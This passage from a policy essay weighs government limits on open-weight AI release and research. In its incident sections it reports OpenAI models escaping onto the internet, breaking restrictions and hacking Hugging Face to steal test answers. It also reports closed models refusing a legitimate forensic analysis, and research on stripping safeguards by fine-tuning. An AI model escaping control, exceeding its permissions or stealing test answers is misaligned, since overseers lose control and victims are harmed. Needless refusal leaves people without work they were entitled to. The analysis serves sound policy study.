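PauseAI's limits apply mainly to training and deployment. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version of its proposal would have governments withdraw models already in use. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which models run. The AI Futures Project's plan goes furthest, because it would let governments monitor nearly all large-scale use of AI.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects mainly to that monitoring. According to the essay, the plan would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that reliably kept no record of users' requests, but up to 100 billion for services without this protection. The essay argues that open weights protect privacy because a medium-sized company can run a model on its own servers, and individuals can choose a provider that keeps no records. It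 adds that even people who never use these options benefit from being able to switch to them, as they do with strong encryption.

One author replied that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights. Another reader warned that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics. An author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought the defences built under the plan in the early 2030s might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

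## American bills and government controls that resemble the plans

Bills in Congress include some of the ideas in these plans, such as government testing of the largest models, a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. None has become law, but in June 2026 the Trump administration began, in practice, to decide when companies could release their most capable models.

A bill can resemble an advocacy group's plan without the group having helped shape it. The clearest link is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. It would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter and its 2025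 statement on superintelligence.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would make developers submit their largest models to a testing programme in the Department of Energy. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up a safety review office in the Department of Commerce.

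S. 2938 applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for ControlAI's training licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 40% of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not cover it. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would pass the bill's threshold in about a month.

Anyone deploying a covered system would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requested, which could include code, training data and weights. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly includes open-source release. PauseAI's proposal and ControlAI's British bill leave open whether such a release counts as deployment. A developer that published its weights but kept its code secret would also be deploying the system, since the weights would have left its custody.

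The department would try to break the model's safeguards and then give the developer a report on the risks, but the developer would not have to pass a test. A company that had cooperated fully could publish the weights the next day, whatever the report found. This makes the bill much weaker than a licensing requirement, though it could lead to one. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

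An open-weight developer would lose little by handing over its weights, since it intends to publish them anyway, but it might be more reluctant to hand over its training data. The fine for refusing, or for deploying a system without complying, would be at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't specify when an unlawful open release ends. A developer could argue that its violation stopped when it took the file down, but a prosecutor could reply that the public still had access through other people's copies.

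The duties would also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use. A start-up that downloaded a model above the threshold, fine-tuned it heavily and sold access to the result would therefore have to join the programme, even if the original developer had already done so. The bill doesn't define a substantial modification.

The blog Chemical Facility Security News noted in *Review* (2025) that the bill would not empower the department to regulate developers. But it called the requirement to provide information, backed by fines, a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into active regulation. As of June 2026, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee with two cosponsors, one from each party, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Blackburn's Senate office has published a summary of a wider technology bill that includes an Energy Department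 programme with the same name.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before its full text was public (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). They unveiled it on 23 September, and Sanders has since introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) links to that version.

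The sponsors were responding partly to recent accidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet in July and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as systems that outperform people at most cognitive tasks or that could work out and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or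 selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

This is close to ControlAI's licensing plan. Both use the same compute threshold and require permission at two stages. But the regulator would be less independent, because ControlAI wants a bipartisan panel of commissioners, whereas the president can normally fire the head of a cabinet department at will.

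The bill's rules could severely affect open models, though neither the sponsors' one-page summary nor their first announcement mentions them. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Someone who kept a downloaded model with either ability would possess a forbidden system, even if they hadn't trained or modified it. Miotti's 2023 treaty would also have banned possession, but only of models above a compute threshold. Users could look up that threshold, but they can't easily find out everything a model can do.

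The sponsors' summary also counts a system as superintelligent if it "can easily be modified" to reach human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. S. 2938 uses the same phrase in its definition, though it doesn't ban such systems. The phrase matters most for open weights, because outsiders can modify them. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would have to consider what others could add by fine-tuning, as well as what it found in its own tests.

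Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 10^25 operations, so the pause's threshold, read literally, would cover any fine-tuning of it, however small. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, would fall below the threshold, but the ban on precursor characteristics could still apply.

Sanders and Casar say the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do this if one company held the only copy of a model, but it could not reach downloaded copies abroad. A British court would face the same limit under ControlAI's bill. To address foreign development, the sponsors propose pursuing international agreements and using export controls.

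Individuals who violated or tried to evade the bans could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill extends criminal liability to reckless violations and defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It also points out that the sponsors have described today's models as able to automate AI research and hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that companies are already selling. This is a strong objection to the drafting, particularly because the sponsors present the pause on advanced AI as temporary, while the permanent ban on systems with any precursor characteristic could keep many of the same models off the market after the pause ended. ControlAI's British bill avoids some of this problem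 by excluding AI research in which a person approves each major stage.

Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

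### How a voluntary framework came to resemble a licence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to frontier models before release, for up to 30 days according to the legal publication Lawfare. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

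Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release. Officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly treat a government request as optional.

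The order's disclaimer did not prevent this, because it provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, which leaves the government free to use powers it has under other laws. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site.

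### What the controls could do about open weights

The export controls worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models itself, so one order to the company cut off every member of the public. If Anthropic had published the weights, the Commerce Department could have told the company, and perhaps American hosting sites, to take them down. But people who already had copies could have kept using them, including people abroad, whom export controls are meant to keep from getting sensitive technology.

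OpenAI's limited preview is also hard to reproduce with an open-weight model. A developer could send the weights to a few trusted partners, but each would hold a complete copy that could leak, as LLaMA did in 2023. OpenAI's partners used GPT-5.6 without receiving the weights, so the company could have ended their access.

For an open-weight model, the government's best opportunity to intervene is therefore the period of early access. Testers with the weights could fine-tune the model to see what outsiders might turn it into, and officials could then press the developer not to publish. This depends on the developer telling the government in advance, because officials could punish a company that published without warning but could not undo the release.

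### Comparison with ControlAI's proposal

In its 2025 briefs, ControlAI asked Congress for a licensing law and an independent regulator. The administration created similar controls without either. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration had no explicit authority from Congress to control model releases. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls, though ControlAI wants AI oversight moved out of the department.

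Developers could read ControlAI's criteria, though some are vague. But in *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball (2026) wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew the government's requirements in 2026. Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, added that officials had dismissed the new head of the government's AI testing centre within days of his appointment. Much of the centre's staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work.

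ControlAI would also require permission before a large training run, while the administration intervened only when models were about to be released or already had been. Under the administration's approach, a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. ControlAI's briefs don't mention publishing weights, and the government's framework is unpublished, so it gives open-weight developers no public rule to follow.

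### The critics' alternatives

Few of the critics want the government to do nothing. Ball considers the security concerns serious but expects that officials will refuse every request for general release if they have no safety standard to apply. A developer earns back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, so a delay of weeks is expensive. Ball also argues that developers need many real users to improve their safeguards, and that limiting frontier AI to a few companies and the government would concentrate power dangerously.

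Ball would have the government certify private auditors, who would check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans and how they use AI to build better AI. Companies might need an audit to operate, or might get legal protection in return for one. He prefers to regulate companies rather than models because models change constantly and better algorithms soon make any compute threshold obsolete. He concedes that auditors would at first judge companies against the companies' own rules. An auditor could examine a company's decision to publish weights, but would have no relationship with the people who later modified them.

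Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed something very similar in June 2026. Their Great American AI Act would establish the existing testing centre in law and define a role for "independent verification organizations", according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The contents list of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) includes a report on the security of model weights and open-source software.

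The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, worries most about abuse of power. It argues that secret rules could let a president give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to let presidents restrict models temporarily, but it wants any restriction, including one on an open-weight model, to be public, open to challenge in court and subject to override by Congress. Court review would protect a developer wrongly forbidden to publish, but it would do less for the public if officials wrongly allowed a release, because no court could recall the weights.

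### After the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. If S. 2938 and S. 5493 don't pass before then, they will expire and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. President Trump could veto any new bill. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested starting with a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason reports that he thought it might attract Republican votes. Days earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

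When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but according to Reason, that bill never defines recursive self-improvement. A law against AI companies running automated research programmes would not affect most open-weight releases. If Casar instead reused the September bill's wording, which covers possession of any system able to automate AI research, even the smaller bill could make it a crime to keep a downloaded model.

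## Whether the irreversibility of weight release justifies restricting it

After a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. The main argument for restricting open release starts from this fact and has four steps:

1. Anyone can copy published weights as often as they like.
2. Anyone who has a copy can train away its safeguards.
3. New methods can later draw out abilities that nobody knew about at release.
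4. A recall, a shutdown order or a pause therefore can't reach the model, however dangerous it turns out to be.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made a version of this argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he warned that spreading very powerful models "openly in perpetuity" could create an unstable world that people couldn't control. He also said "we should open source all the ones we can that don't impose those risks". This position would require someone to decide before release which models are safe enough.

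### Where the plans' powers fail

Developers cannot recall open weights once people have copied them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. If OpenAI withdrew that model, the downloaded copies would keep working, as they would after a destruction order under ControlAI's British bill. Licence terms don't do much to control how people use the copies either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited.

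Removable safeguards weaken any system of advance approval. A regulator might license a model because it refuses dangerous requests, but someone else could remove that safeguard and publish the altered version the next day.

S. 2938 and the conditional treaty rely on tests. Testers can try fine-tuning a model before its release, but they can't try methods that nobody has invented yet. In February 2025, for example, researchers showed that training an existing open model on about 1,000 worked examples could teach it to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics. Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B seven months earlier, so no tester could have tried this method on it before release. A pause on large training runs wouldn't prevent such discoveries. Even MIRI's limit on further training wouldn't, because training on 1,000 examples takes far too little computation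 to reach it.

Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a restriction, though. Nobody can recall a scientific paper or a piece of free software either. Irreversibility raises the cost of a mistake, but the case for restriction also depends on how likely a mistake is. Suppose a government could delay a release by T months. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, q the chance that the delay would reveal the danger if it exists, H the harm that keeping the weights private would then prevent, and B the monthly benefit of having the model public. Delay is worthwhile if

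p × q × H > B × T

If a closed model proves harmful, the damage is smaller because the developer can withdraw the model when trouble starts. For a small open model, the probability of harm may be close to zero. Supporters and opponents of restricting weight release disagree mostly about how likely and how severe the harm from the most capable open models would be. Both the likelihood and the severity would fall if developers could build safeguards that other people couldn't remove.

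### How well safeguards survive tampering

So far, the safeguards on open-weight models can't withstand tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They searched for the most damaging version of each attack that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, since an attacker gains little from a harmful model that is no longer competent. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help.

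The researchers pushed every model above 0.74. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 in a smaller follow-up test. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards, so a company adapting a model for customer service might weaken them by accident.

Hardening helped little. One method lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cut the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18%. Another lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack. But against a full-strength attack, neither of the two most carefully tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that teach a model to refuse, and most of their models were small.

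Tests of larger models support the same conclusion. A May 2026 investigation involving the Financial Times, cited by Forkast, found that people could remove the protections on major open models within minutes. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Attackers can trick closed models too, but the developer can fix the flaw for all users at once.

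### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, chosen by keywords linked to hazardous biology. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

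The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models largely resisted this training, as measured by questions on harmless biology used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. They withstood it more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

That is a considerable improvement, but the attack was cheap. By the usual formula, it took

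6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

A single H100 running at 40% of peak speed could do that in about nine hours. MIRI's agreement would let anyone use up to 10^22 FLOP, about 800 times as much, for fine-tuning without permission. The experiment doesn't show whether the filter would survive an attacker who used the whole allowance.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody supplies with a question, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning.

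Later studies are mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering works better as models grow, but warned that very capable models might learn from the few dangerous passages the filter misses. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing knowledge doesn't determine how quickly a model can relearn it. Part of the resistance in the *Deep Ignorance* models may come from how their weights happen to be arranged.

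Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when developers remove a whole scientific field from the training data, and that it does little to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language. They are unsure whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask developers to filter biology data, but has no comparable safeguard to demand against hacking.

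### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between a closed model and an equally capable open one gives governments and companies time to prepare. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured this delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks that a model had to break into by itself. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. For most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months.

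AISI also found that the open models were cheaper to use. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 equal in general ability to a closed model released six months earlier, and equal in hacking ability to one released four months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

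Single test scores can make the gap between open and closed models look too small. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one hacking test, but Epoch AI's combined measure put it months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models for tests they can see.

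Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, which is little time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. If governments start discussing open release only after a closed model shows a dangerous ability, people will probably be able to download a similar model before the discussion ends.

### The risk added by one more model

Critics of restriction argue that governments should count only the harm a new open model adds to what people can already do. Someone planning an attack already has search engines, older open models and closed models that can be tricked. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) finds little evidence that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk. It argues that restrictions need strong evidence and that society has other defences, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It accepts that a dangerous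 open model may be impossible to withdraw.

That was a reasonable reading of the evidence on misuse in August 2025, but it is now harder to defend for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases, which a person with modest means could afford. The evidence on biology is weaker, because the tests described here measure knowledge and refusals, which don't show that anyone could make a weapon.

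Another weakness of counting only added harm is that each release becomes part of what people can already do, so the next, slightly stronger model will again seem to add little. A regulator could approve ten such models in a row and end up with a danger it would have refused in one step. It could avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest models already available.

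The critics have a better case on loss of control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But closed models are months ahead of open ones, so a system that could escape human control would probably appear first inside a company that keeps its weights private. A ban on publishing weights would not affect that system, whereas MIRI's proposed limits on training might prevent it.

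Publishing the weights would still matter afterwards, because thousands of people could run a similar model without monitoring it, and no company could switch off every copy. Tse and colleagues themselves recommend stricter safety limits for open models than for closed ones, since the developer can't add protections after release.

### Models for defenders

An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of open weights their best example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent broke into the company's systems over a weekend, stole passwords and keys, and moved between its computers. The company first sent its log of more than 17,000 events to leading closed models for analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished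 in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant the company could analyse the log without sending the stolen credentials in it to anyone else.

Hugging Face didn't know at first who had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) revealed on 21 July that the attack came from its own closed models, including an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

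The incident supports both sides. Keeping the weights private didn't stop OpenAI from losing control of its models, and an open model helped the victim respond. But OpenAI could then deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access, which nobody could have done with a published model.

The case for defensive use is weaker against deliberate misuse. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replied that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which update their systems slowly, but a large technology company with its own security team could gain more than its attackers.

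Closed developers could also give trusted defenders versions with fewer refusals, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Joining beforehand would have solved the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its stolen credentials to a supplier. It advises others to have a model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Restricting only future, stronger models would leave defenders with GLM-5.2, although it would become less useful as attackers got better tools.

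### Concentration of power

If only a few companies hold the best models, everyone else depends on those companies' prices, rules and judgement. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism". It also reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. With open weights, a hospital can adapt a model to its patients without sending their records to the developer, and an auditor can look for hidden faults.

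This objection is stronger against some plans than others. A rule that forbids publishing weights but lets closed companies keep training would widen their lead, and the AI Futures Project's plan comes close to such a rule. ControlAI's licences could have the same effect if regulators counted every downloaded copy. MIRI's halt would also stop the leading companies, so it would keep the gap between companies roughly the same, but it would give inspectors and two governments great power over AI.

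Open release also distributes power less evenly than its supporters suggest. Running the largest open models takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, which is why Tse and colleagues argue that well-resourced attackers are the main misuse risk for frontier models. The same costs keep many small companies and poorer countries from running these models.

Spreading power also makes misuse easier, because criminals can download the model too. The objection answers concerns about loss of control only while people can still control the system. If a superintelligence escaped everyone's control, wider ownership of its weights would not give anyone more power over it.

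### Research access

Much safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers can't examine a model's internal workings through a chatbot. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety studies of a near-frontier model possible, and the tampering experiments above also depended on open models. Such research matters even to people who want a halt, because MIRI would end the halt it proposes only after researchers had solved alignment.

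The objection is strong against a ban on all open weights, but none of the main plans proposes one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models, and *TamperBench* mostly used models with eight billion parameters or fewer. But researchers need larger models to test whether the results hold near the frontier. The AI Futures Project proposes giving them supervised access to such models, though a company or government that controlled the access could shut out its critics.

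Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first and publishing the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Staged release makes sense when testers could find a serious problem in the time available. But two weeks would not have been long enough to anticipate the 2025 reasoning method, and the developer still has to decide at the end whether to give up control of the model.

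### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Controlled trials would provide the most useful evidence on misuse. Researchers could give one group a new open model with its safeguards removed, and another group the tools already available, including older open models. If the first group did no better at safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks, the case for restricting that model would be weak. Investigators could also record which models real attackers use. In its first report, Hugging Face couldn't say whether its attacker had used an open or closed model.

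The amount of computation needed to undo filtering at full scale also matters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures, in biological models of several sizes, how much computation it takes to restore the abilities that filtering removed. A similar study of frontier language models would help regulators. If recovery took more than 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's ban on larger fine-tuning runs would apply, and 16 unmonitored H100s would need months. A developer could then perhaps publish a filtered model fairly safely. Chip monitoring would offer no protection if recovery took a day on one chip.

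To assess the risk of loss of control, researchers would need to learn whether a modified open model could copy itself to new computers, earn money to pay for them and avoid shutdown for longer than defenders took to find it. They would have to test this in a sealed environment and repeat the test as new methods appeared, including on models released years earlier.

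## Restricting the publication of AI capabilities research

New methods can make a model more capable after people download it, as the 2025 work on reasoning showed. Limits on chips and large training runs don't prevent this, so MIRI would also outlaw some AI research, including its publication. PauseAI's narrower proposal would limit only what researchers publish. Both proposals would be hard to enact in the United States, where courts almost never let the government forbid a publication in advance.

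### Why MIRI would stop research as well as training

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit over time, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that produces them. Much of this progress is gradual. On the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If this continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

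Other advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times MIRI's limit for new models. After another advance as large as the transformer, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit. Governments could lower the limit in time to account for gradual progress, but they might have no warning of a breakthrough.

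Researchers could also find a way to build AI that needs far less hardware than today's large neural networks. Scher and colleagues take the fact that people learn from much less data than current models do as evidence that much more efficient methods exist. Limits on chips would offer little protection against such a discovery.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, concludes that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. This is hard to dispute for a halt that might last decades, but a government that wanted a pause of only a year or two could instead lower its compute threshold as algorithms improved.

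### What the agreement restricts

Article VIII of MIRI's November agreement covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the computation they need;
- methods for training a model across many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training;
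- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division, part of the agreement's Technical Body, would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring, but member states would have to prevent banned research. The division would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies and could change it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

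The agreement also forbids members to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, which includes funding, teaching and publishing it. MIRI made this list broad so that nobody could evade the ban by splitting a project between countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

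This clause could affect open-weight releases, because a developer that publishes weights must also reveal the model's architecture for anyone to run it. If the architecture is new and much more efficient, the release could amount to publishing banned research, even if the model is small enough to train without approval.

The September treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website was broader, restricting any improvement to frontier methods that raised capability or efficiency, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November article adds the words "significantly" and "dramatically", which seems to leave minor improvements unrestricted. But in its notes on the article, MIRI still calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including better ways of running a finished model. The notes fit MIRI's argument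 better than the article does, since gradual progress consists largely of small improvements, but scientists would find the article's wording easier to accept.

### Finding forbidden research

MIRI's enforcement plan relies on there being few people who can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab in 2025, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

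American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had done restricted work or worked in neighbouring fields. They could also monitor these researchers' employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. The September treaty would also have provided for tracking researchers' whereabouts. Anyone who accidentally discovered a forbidden method could report it through a secure channel, and employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers.

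Scher and colleagues would combine penalties with incentives. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work. They also suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, polygraph tests, sting operations and official review of papers before publication. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed could do that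 much computation in about three days. MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need bigger training runs to find out which ones. This makes the agreement's list of approved training methods useful, because a secret group could test ideas on a few chips but would want a large data centre to train a powerful model. Inspectors there would check the training code for unfamiliar methods, perhaps with AI software that kept trade secrets from human inspectors. Scher concedes that this check would miss a group with its own secret data centre. He also warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

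### PauseAI's limits on publication and the 2023 treaty

PauseAI asked governments in 2024 to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, because another advance like the transformer could come at any time. It would also limit publication of decentralised training methods and of "runtime" improvements, which can change what existing models can do. The runtime limits matter most for open weights, because these improvements need no further training.

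PauseAI suggests that governments could enforce these limits much as they enforce bans on illegal pornography. The comparison is weak because websites can automatically recognise copies of a known image, but people can describe the same algorithm in many ways. American law also gives child abuse images no free-speech protection, while it strongly protects scientific papers.

The proposal would also leave private research unrestricted. A company that discovered a better algorithm could keep it secret and use it in any training run that was still legal, whereas MIRI's agreement could make the research itself illegal.

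Miotti's 2023 treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that makes advanced AI more capable or reduces the computation, data, time or money needed to develop it. PauseAI and MIRI want to restrict much the same research, but the treaty does not restrict it or its publication. Instead, states would meet at least once a year to review the compute thresholds, and after a sudden breakthrough the next meeting could come too late.

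### What American free-speech law would allow

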